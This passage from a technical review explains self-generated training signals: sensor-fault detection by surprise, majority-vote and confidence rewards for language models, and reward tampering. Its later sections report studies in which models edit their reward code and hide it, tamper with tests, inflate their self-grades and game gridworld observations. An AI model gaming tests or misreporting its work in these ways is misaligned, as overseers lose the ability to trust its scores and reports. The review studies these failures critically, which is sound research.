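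The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots move toward goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In CARLA, up to five sensors failed during three tasks: stopping at a sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. The faults included random noise, glare that whitened the image, shifts in brightness and frames that arrived late. The agents were not told which sensors had failed. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that their method generally scored highest as more sensors failed. When the fault was random noise, their method roughly matched an agent trained on images with that noise, although it had not been trained on any itself.

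The method doesn't need a majority of working sensors, because it compares each one with the model's prediction. But if every sensor fails, it can only choose among bad readings, and no test covered that case. Four of the seven CARLA sensors were versions of the same overhead view. The researchers could corrupt each one separately, but in a real car, one upstream fault might affect all four.

According to an appendix to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, every agent did somewhat worse when frames arrived late, including the one that used surprise. A late frame is an old but real image, so it may look plausible on its own. The experiments didn't cover slow drift, and they introduced faults only after training, when the world model could no longer learn them.

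### Why a poor goal can be a good alarm

When an agent is rewarded for low surprise, training favors whatever lowers surprise, and a dark room or a dead sensor does so very effectively. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the driving policy on the task's reward, so it had no incentive to reduce surprise. Surprise is also easier to use as an alarm than as a reward, because an alarm only requires a broken sensor to be more surprising than a working one, whether or not predictable situations are good. The alarm correctly stays off on a street where nothing happens. A mistaken alarm may make the agent lose one useful reading, whereas training can turn a mistaken reward into a habit.

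Surprise also needs no examples of the faults it is meant to catch. For cars with a single camera, the researchers tried two ways of deciding when to reject an image and rely on the world model's prediction instead. One used surprise. The other was a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random noise. These are the average scores on the four-lane task when 75 percent of images were faulty:

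| Fault | Surprise | Classifier trained on random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 242 | 572 |
| Blocked patches | 276 | 484 |
| Shifted colors | 106 | −188 |
| Unstable brightness | 72 | −466 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 |

The classifier was much better on the fault it was trained on and on blocked patches, and much worse on the other faults. The scores varied widely, so the smaller differences mean little. In their main single-camera tests, Zollicoffer and colleagues instead measured the error in reconstructing an image, and set the limit at five standard deviations from its normal average.

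Choosing the least surprising sensors can recreate the dark-room problem on a small scale. A sensor that provides no information doesn't change the model's belief, so its divergence is zero and it looks perfectly reliable. Zollicoffer and colleagues let the designer specify sensors that the agent must keep using, which would limit this problem if those sensors work.

### Real events that look like faults

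A large divergence shows that a reading and a prediction disagree, but not which of them is wrong. If a child steps out from behind a parked car and only the camera has a clear view, the camera image might lower the probability of a clear road from 90 to 10 percent. The image's surprise is then 1.76, the same as if static had caused the change, and the agent may discard the only sensor that shows the child. False alarms are most likely for events that were rare in the world model's training data, which include many of the emergencies when a correct reading matters most.

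Zollicoffer and colleagues briefly tested an agent on real but unfamiliar events in Crafter, a survival game. They made some cows attack like zombies, added an enemy that looked harmless on the agent's danger map, and turned the grass yellow. The agent received six representations of the same overhead view, such as a grayscale image and a map of nearby objects. Ignoring the surprising representations tended to improve its scores. This makes sense for the yellow grass, because the color was irrelevant. With the attacking cows, the improvement doesn't show that the agent recognized the danger, since ignoring unfamiliar evidence may have just returned it to behavior that already worked reasonably well. The researchers didn't measure how often the agent discarded a true warning, only its scores.

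A false alarm can be less harmful if the system responds to it safely. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over when it rejects its camera image. Pulling over is sensible whether the camera is broken or a child is in the road, while ignoring the camera and driving on is safe only if the camera is broken.

Waiting to see whether the surprise fades would help separate real changes from random noise, because a model can learn to predict a lasting change but not noise. It would not help separate real changes from a constant sensor error, because the model can learn to predict both. Suppose the table robot's tray suddenly seems to hold 200 grams more than expected. The household may have bought heavier plates, or the scale may have started adding 200 grams to every load. The surprise is equally large in both cases and fades equally fast. To find out which happened, the robot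 would have to weigh something whose weight it already knows.

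## Agreement and confidence as rewards in language models

A language model trained on its own agreement or confidence has no outside reference, such as the known weight that the table robot needed. Training rewards the answers that the model gives most often or most confidently. This requires no answer key, and early on it can work about as well as training with one. If training continues, the model usually gets worse while the reward keeps rising.

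### The formulas

If â is the most common of the model's answers to a question, the majority-vote reward for answer a_i is

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which introduced this reward in 2025, takes 64 votes per question. Voting suits questions with short answers, such as numbers, but not programming, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

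Confidence rewards need only one answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and at position t it gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p_t(v). Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from U, the distribution in which all V tokens are equally likely, and averages this over the T tokens of the answer:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σ_t KL[U ‖ p_t] = (1/T) Σ_t [−log V − (1/V) Σ_v log p_t(v)].

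An entropy reward penalizes spread-out probabilities directly:

entropy reward = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v).

Here are both measures for one position and an invented vocabulary of four tokens:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 2.08 |

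Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that neither measure depends on which token the model then writes. Two other rewards are calculated from the probabilities of the written tokens. The first, called trajectory-level entropy, is their average log-probability, (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t). The second is the product of their probabilities.

Because none of these formulas contains the correct answer, they can guide a model toward it only if the model is more often right when its confidence is high or its answers agree.

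### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards do the same thing, which is to sharpen the model's existing preferences. The argument is easiest to follow for the majority vote. In the drawer example, the best policy multiplied each rollout's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescaled the results. With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the rest, so if the winner had probability p, its new probability is

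p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is the same as multiplying the winner's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 when β = 0.5. An answer that wins the vote with 10 percent of the samples would rise to 45 percent, then 86 percent, then 98 percent if it kept winning, whether or not it is correct.

Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the winner's share still approaches 100 percent if the same answer always wins and every update raises its share. They checked this by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winners began with 7 to 15 percent of the samples and had at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. The proof covers only majority voting. They sketch a similar argument for most of the other rewards, but self-certainty needs a separate one because a very unlikely answer can also score highly on it.

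In another test, they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely token. In 22 cases, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Sharpening therefore helps when the model already favors the right answer and hurts when it favors a wrong one.

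### The rise and the fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority vote and once with rewards based on an answer key. Majority voting at first scored as well as or better than the answer key on three sets of competition problems, but its scores then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi cite a run from the same paper in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. In another study they describe, the share of correct answers dropped from 44.0 to 2.4 percent while the training reward rose.

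He and colleagues delayed the collapse by tuning the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Voting over more samples brought the collapse sooner. With 32 samples per question the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer completed the full pass without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so training pushes the model toward that answer faster.

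He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their own runs leave some room for doubt, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked reasoning kept more than 80 percent of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, and the collapse test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 percent of rewards are correct, so the test requires an answer key, although they describe it as needing none.

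The models failed in different ways, depending on the reward:

- When the reward was the product of the token probabilities, answers became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over the tokens, so a model can improve its score by adding text it finds easy to predict, and a phrase it has just written several times is very easy to predict.
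- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly. A vote looks only at the final answer, so padding or shortening the text earns nothing directly.

### Confidence rewards for writing code

How training collapses depends on more than the reward formula. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four confidence rewards, each averaged over the answer's length, with rewards from running test cases.

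Rewarding confidence worked well for a short time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the model trained on token entropy solved 16.6 percent after 30 steps, while the model trained on test results solved 15.4 percent after 100. But all four confidence rewards then stalled or declined. Self-certainty, one of the two most stable rewards in He and colleagues' experiments, did worst here, with 9.3 percent after 200 steps. Gupta and Joshi list its stability as an open disagreement. In one study they cite, the model in training exploited self-certainty scores from a fixed copy of itself by about step 100, while scores from the changing model held up for all 150 steps of the run.

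In the programming experiment, answers shrank under every confidence reward, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With test results as the reward, they still averaged about 5,300. The shorter answers contained less reasoning and more repetition. Some of the early gain may have come from the shortening, since training limited answers to 8,192 tokens and a long answer could be cut off. When Jin and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens in the evaluation at step 80, the model trained on test results scored 17.9 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for the best confidence reward.

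Performance in mathematics also fell. Between steps 80 and 105, one confidence-trained model went from solving 76.7 percent of problems from a 2024 competition in at least one of 32 attempts to solving 60.0 percent. Training first on self-certainty and then on test results ended up no better than training on test results from the start.

### Wrong votes and right rewards

Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when the most common answer is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one TTRL run, the most common answer was correct on only 37 percent of questions (label accuracy), but 92 percent of individual answers received the reward an answer key would have given them (reward accuracy).

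Suppose a model answers a question 64 times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Six answers agree on a wrong number, four give the right one, and the other 54 are scattered over many other wrong numbers, none of which appears more than five times. The six receive 1 when they should receive 0, and the four correct answers receive 0 when they should receive 1. The 54 scattered answers correctly receive 0, so 54 of the 64 rewards are right.

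This protection comes entirely from the scattered answers, and training removes them. Here is how the same question might develop:

| Votes for the wrong winner | Votes for the right answer | Scattered wrong answers | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 54 | 84% |
| 20 | 3 | 41 | 64% |
| 40 | 1 | 23 | 36% |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All 64 rewards are correct if the right answer wins the vote, and all are wrong if the model unanimously gives a wrong answer. Reward accuracy therefore equals label accuracy once the model answers every question unanimously. In the TTRL run, reward accuracy could in principle have dropped from 92 to 37 percent without the majority answer changing on any question. A drop in reward accuracy, like the one from 0.80 to 0.48, may mean that the model has become more certain of old mistakes rather than made new ones.

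High reward accuracy is also a weaker guide to the direction of learning than it seems. For verifiers, that direction depended on J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. When a wrong answer wins the vote, the vote rejects every correct answer, so ρ⁻ = 1 and J = −ρ⁺. In the first row, the vote rewards 6 of the 60 wrong answers, so J = −0.1. Although 84 percent of the rewards are right, training on this question alone would favor the wrong number.

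### How a model can beat its own vote

If majority-vote training only made a model more likely to give its original most common answer to each question, the trained model could at best match the accuracy of a vote among its original answers. He and colleagues found that it can do much better. On 30 competition problems from 2024, a vote among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct 50.8 percent of the time before training. After majority-vote training on the same problems, the model's single answers were correct 68.1 percent of the time, so training on some questions must have improved its answers to others.

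Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each question in a training batch contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the network's weights, and training adds these gradients into one update to the weights that all questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm to the model's answers to that question. The harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes point in the same direction.

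Suppose a batch of B questions contributes gradients of equal length s, and any two of them have an average cosine of ρ. (The cosine is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.) The length of their sum is

s √(B[1 + (B − 1)ρ]).

Unrelated errors have ρ = 0, so 256 of them add up to only 16s. With an answer key, Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.022 on questions with a correct vote, which is enough for 256 such gradients to add up to about 41s. With 1,024 questions, the unrelated errors add up to 32s and the useful gradients to 155s, so the useful part grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger. The errors of the majority vote had an average cosine of at most 0.0006, about the same as for a random reward.

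They then computed the update each reward would produce from the same answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means that, apart from sampling noise, the update points in the same direction as the update from the answer key. Estimates can be slightly above 1 by chance.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the answer key's update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
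| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |

The two keys with 20.4 percent errors differ only in which answers they mark incorrectly, and in one of them the errors are random. The other marks the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, so its errors favor brevity on every question and reinforce one another. Self-certainty has a milder version of this problem because it favors a confident style everywhere. With the adjustment for length, its cosine fell to between 0.76 and 0.79 on two Llama models. The cosine for majority voting stayed within the margin of error of 1 on all five models tested.

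These comparisons leave out questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. An answer key gives the model nothing to learn from on those questions, but a majority vote still rewards the most common mistake. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the comparison used 164 of the 256 questions in a batch, also leaving out those that the model always got right. The close match therefore holds for questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

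The training runs provide some further support for the vote. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the untrained model would produce by chance. Problems that started with a correct majority lost it no more often than resampling alone would explain.

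Training with the answer key still gave better results. On all 500 problems of MATH-500, the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with the vote and to 84.5 percent with the key. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with the vote and 26.2 with the key. The vote's errors also accumulated slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would. The analysis covers only about the first 20 steps, while He and colleagues' default runs lasted hundreds. The two studies are therefore compatible, since the updates can agree closely at first and the models can still end up very different.

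Some of these gains may have little to do with the votes, because random rewards also raised Qwen models' scores on popular benchmarks. But random rewards probably can't explain the whole improvement. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 competition problems by 27 points, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, while Shao and colleagues got a gain of 10 points from random rewards.

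The explanation also implies that voting should fail when a model makes the same mistake on many questions, as it would with a common misconception. Yang and colleagues similarly say that feedback in general becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

### Why small sets are safer

Voting is most dependable when a model trains on a small set of questions, such as the ones it is about to be tested on. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 40 competition problems raised its scores on those problems and on a different competition.

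This is surprising at first, because Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model keeps returning to the same questions, and 600 steps on 32 problems means seeing each one about 600 times. One explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that the model memorizes a few answers without changing much otherwise. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half as much as with 512. GRPO probably also contributes, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. Once the model answers the 32 questions consistently, it has almost nothing left to train on, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions that it still answers inconsistently.

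Errors on the training questions become permanent. In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's vote was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the votes was correct, but the model's scores on two other sets of problems improved. Almost none of the votes used as labels were correct, so this gain resembles the ones from random rewards and isn't evidence that the model learned any mathematics from the votes.

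### Losses hidden in an average

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked every problem during majority-vote training of three models. In results pooled across the models and two benchmarks, the models lost 21.6 percent of problems and newly learned only 0.7 percent, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

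In many of the problems where the correct answer eventually lost the vote, it had started out ahead. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the early votes on these problems, but almost none by the last third of training. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the same answer always wins, but when two answers are close, chance can decide each vote. Each win makes an answer more common and so more likely to win the next vote, until one answer takes over. If that answer is wrong, the correct one then appears too rarely to recover.

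An engineer can watch for this without an answer key by counting the problems whose most common answer changes from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues found that this "flip rate" was high before the model had settled on answers, and that it fell before test accuracy did. But the flip rate also falls when the model settles on correct answers, so a low rate alone isn't a warning.

The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B lost 53.8 percent of problems and Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.8 percent. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.8 percent, which fits the low losses Wilson and colleagues saw in its base version.

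The comparison of 21.6 with 0.7 percent probably makes voting look worse than it is. A problem counted as lost if the model's accuracy on it started at 50 percent or more and fell by over 20 points, but as learned only if accuracy started below 15 percent and reached at least 50. So a fall from 75 to 54 percent counted as a loss, while a rise from 20 to 90 percent did not count as a gain. The starting accuracy was also an average over the first three checkpoints, which would hide any quick improvement. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 rose from 52.9 to 89.1 percent, yet only 0.4 percent of the problems counted as learned.

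The figures for Llama are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy on its lost problems fell by an average of 63 points. If those were 53.8 percent of all problems, they alone would have lowered the overall score by 34 points, but the score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. The remaining problems would have had to improve by an average of about 91 points, and Lin and colleagues report nothing close to that. The accuracy they tracked during training must differ from the test score in some way they don't explain. It is fairly clear that averages can hide losses, but it isn't clear how large these losses were.

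To reduce them, Lin and colleagues lowered the rewards on problems whose most common answer kept changing, gave a small reward to any runner-up with at least a quarter of the answers, and often skipped problems on which the model had settled on one answer after several had competed. Average scores on four benchmarks were 2 to 5 points higher than with ordinary majority-vote training. But the method can't tell which runner-up is correct, and in the example with 64 votes, the right answer had only four and would have received no reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods of this type delay collapse but can't correct a mistake that most of the model's answers share, whereas even a few outside checks can.

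## Agents that can alter the signals they are trained on

A model that trains on majority votes influences its reward only through its answers, but other agents have more direct control. A robot can turn its camera away from the table, and a coding agent may have permission to edit the tests that score it. Theorists studied such agents long before language models provided real examples. In one early result that favors self-generated signals, an agent that seeks only knowledge gains little by deceiving its own senses.

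### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At step t, the world sends out an observation e_t. The agent's action includes a program d_t for the box, and what the agent observes is

o_t = d_t(e_t).

Suppose an agent's inputs pass through a box that runs a program on them. At first, the program leaves the inputs unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program. A robot clearing a table could use such a box to see a clear table whatever was on it. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

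Ring and Orseau gave the box to four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent starts with a probability for every program that could be its environment, discards the programs that its observations contradict, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The agents differ in what they count as utility:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
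| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The share of possible environments it has ruled out | Avoids constant use |

The reward-seeking agent needs to be fairly sure that it has a box before it must use it. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box earns 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is at least P. Honest behavior earns r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will certainly use the box once

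P > Pr̄ + 1 − P, or P(2 − r̄) > 1, which gives P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is two thirds if honest reward averages one half, and about 91 percent if it averages 0.9. It stays below 100 percent as long as honest reward is less than perfect, so strong enough evidence of a box always makes the agent switch. The agent may switch at a lower probability, because the calculation assumes the worst about a missing box and the best about honest work. If the agent expected r̄ from honest work with or without a box, it would switch at P > r̄, which is one half in the first example.

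The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so a goal that takes ten steps to reach honestly is worth 2⁻¹⁰. If the agent assigns probability P to being able to fake the goal in three steps, trying to fake it is worth at least P × 2⁻³. The agent therefore prefers faking once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent.

The prediction-seeking agent replaces its observations with ones it can easily predict. The goal-seeking agent also has to replace its observations, so neither agent can see what is happening in the world. The reward-seeking agent can overwrite only its reward and keep its other observations accurate, which makes it better able to protect this arrangement. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive,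 because its reward stays at 1 as long as its program stays intact.

### Why knowledge is harder to fake

The knowledge-seeking agent wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing from the output. Suppose it considers eight environments equally likely, and all of them contain the box. If it programs the box to show a blank screen, it will see a blank screen in all eight, so it can't rule any out. If it instead looks in a drawer that holds a spoon in only four of the eight, it can rule out four whatever it sees. Two more such observations could leave one. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would add.

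Ring and Orseau argue only that the knowledge-seeking agent won't use the box consistently, and their argument covers an optimal version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove it.

They also assume that nothing in the environment is truly random. Orseau says in the interview the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which is the noisy-television problem. He adds that one could reasonably call this self-delusion.

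Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed what the agent maximizes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call the older agent entropy-seeking and the newer one information-seeking. The entropy-seeking agent values an observation by how uncertain its outcome is. The information-seeking agent subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew which environment it was in:

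information gain = H(outcome) − average H(outcome | environment).

A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and knowing the environment doesn't reduce it, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A drawer that is equally likely to be full or empty also has an uncertainty of 1 bit, but knowing the environment would remove it, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1. The entropy-seeking agent values both at 1 bit, and it can flip the coin forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two agents are the same when the environment is deterministic, because knowing the environment then leaves no uncertainty to subtract.

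Orseau and his coauthors show that the information-seeking agent does not count noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. If the delusion box could produce random outputs, an entropy-seeking agent could use it to fill its observations with noise and be rewarded indefinitely, whereas an information-seeking agent would gain nothing.

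However, these guarantees depend on calculations that a real agent can't carry out. For agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead, Leike and Hutter show that a program can produce provisional choices that eventually become nearly optimal, but nobody can tell when that has happened. In practice, researchers base exploration bonuses on a neural network's prediction error instead, and an agent can create that error itself. For example, it could program the box to generate random-looking numbers. An ideal agent would know every number in advance, but a network would keep predicting them badly, so the agent would keep receiving the bonus.

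Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. Even a perfect agent of this kind would have no reason to clear a table. As a household robot, it might learn where each plate belongs and how each plate breaks, without preferring either outcome. Its utility includes no reward for clearing tables, which explains both its indifference to the task and its resistance to the box.

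### Three routes to the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate tampering from exploiting a badly written reward. The boat that circled a lagoon for points exploited its score but left the scoring alone. Tampering means changing the process that produces the reward, and an agent can do that by three routes:

| Route | Tampering by the table robot | Is a self-generated signal exposed? |
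| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward function | It overwrites the stored score | Yes: it could overwrite a bonus too, and its behavior also changes the model behind the bonus |
| The people who give feedback | It charms its owner into approving a messy table | Not directly, though people still choose the formula |
| The function's inputs | It points the camera at a bare wall | Yes, if the signal depends on observations |

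Everitt and his coauthors count feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering, because the feedback trains that function. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". In a well-known case of direct tampering, rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure center pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep.

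Everitt and his coauthors draw diagrams of cause and effect to find out what an agent could have a reason to influence as a means to reward. It can have such a reason only if a chain of causes leads from its actions, through the thing it would influence, to the reward. Even then, the incentive isn't certain, because the influence might be too weak or have no effect on the reward.

The same test can be applied to self-generated signals, where several causal chains run from the agent's actions to its reward and the designer can't easily cut them. A curious robot's actions determine what its camera sees, and its bonus is calculated from the camera images. The images also train the world model, so the robot's choices today affect which observations will earn a bonus tomorrow. When the reward comes from a majority vote, the policy supplies every vote that the program counts. Removing human judges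 stops the agent from influencing its reward through them, but it brings the reward closer to the agent's control.

### Models that grade themselves

A language model that grades itself has the simplest possible delusion box. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that such an agent should always prefer tampering if one action gives a reward of 1 in every state and honest actions earn at most r_task < 1 on average. Whichever action the agent takes now, it can earn 1 at every later step by tampering, so the choice affects only the current reward, where tampering gains at least 1 − r_task on average. The result therefore holds however much the agent cares about the future.

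They then trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks for 500 rounds each. In one condition, each model wrote an answer, graded it, and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but an external score set the reward. On one-sentence summaries, where accuracy means overlap with the wording of a reference summary, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When Llama received an external reward and did not grade itself, its accuracy was about 0.20.

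The models' average grade for their own summaries exceeded the average accuracy by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it wasn't. The models therefore gave themselves high grades even without an incentive, although some of the 0.55 may arise because the accuracy measure gives good summaries low scores if their wording differs from the reference. The extra 0.37 is better evidence of tampering, since the two conditions differed only in the source of the reward. It probably results from both higher grades and worse summaries.

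Models that tampered did not always stop doing the task. Mistral still solved about 75 percent of simple arithmetic problems while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that models may inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks because honest work on those tasks is less certain to be rewarded.

### Models that could change their evaluation

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a version of its own reward code. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and tried to hide the change in seven of those. A model trained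 only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

Training away the flattery substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The setup was artificial, since the researchers had told the model it was in training and given it a private space for planning. The experiment showed that the behavior was possible but was weak evidence of how common it would be in ordinary use.

Tampering becomes far more common when training rewards it directly. In Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, small models learned to solve programming problems while they had permission to change the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. Afterwards, the researchers measured how often each model tampered when it had access, and how many problems it solved when it didn't:

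| Model | Access during training | Tampered | Solved without access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 75.2% | 14.0% |

In the Phi and Llama runs, many early attempts at tampering failed, and the models went back to honest solutions after about ten steps. Around step 25 they began tampering again, this time successfully, and it became the dominant behavior. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

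Whether the models went back to tampering depended on how much reward they earned by solving problems honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never resumed tampering, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. Tampering also returned sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. A run without tampering on easy problems is therefore poor evidence that the same model won't tamper with its tests on hard ones.

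Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which eight models could overwrite the program that tested them, but only two learned to exploit this. Both were among six models first trained on example solutions, of which only 1.2 percent contained such cheating. The two began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

There is less evidence about tampering with inputs. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid worlds for safety research into text. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead make all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41, GPT-4.1-mini earned 10.72 and 3.64, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned 5.01 on both.

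These gaps are consistent with tampering, but it may not have been deliberate. Çağatan and Zhao left the objective and the reward out of the prompts, so a model could have altered its view for reasons unrelated to the score. The best possible observed reward was about 55, far above what any model reached. Misunderstanding can also look like good behavior. In a world that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, one model did very well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on other grid worlds, but not on this one.

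In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for tampering in agents that rewrite their own harness, the code around a language model that runs tasks and records results. These systems keep versions that score well, so selection plays the role that reward plays in training. A language model auditor flagged at least one problem in 18.3 percent of iterations for the most constrained of five systems and in 84.6 percent for the worst. In the two systems with the longest runs, the final best agents still contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 flagged changes inherited from their ancestors.

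Those rates probably overstate deliberate interference with the score, because the definition also covers missing records and results with the wrong source, regardless of intent or benefit. In tests with planted changes, the auditor found 74.9 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained 20 harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937²⁰, or about 73 percent. The true false-alarm rate is hard to estimate, because ordinary edits may be easier to recognize as harmless than the planted ones, which were designed to resemble tampering.

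### Whether trained policies seek reward

The theory of tampering assumes an agent that chooses actions because they lead to reward, and Everitt and his coauthors build this assumption into their definition of a reinforcement learning agent. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training need not produce such an agent, because reward acts on a policy from outside, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

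Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits that got the trash into the bin, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. But its training has not made button presses one of its goals, so it has no particular reason to try.

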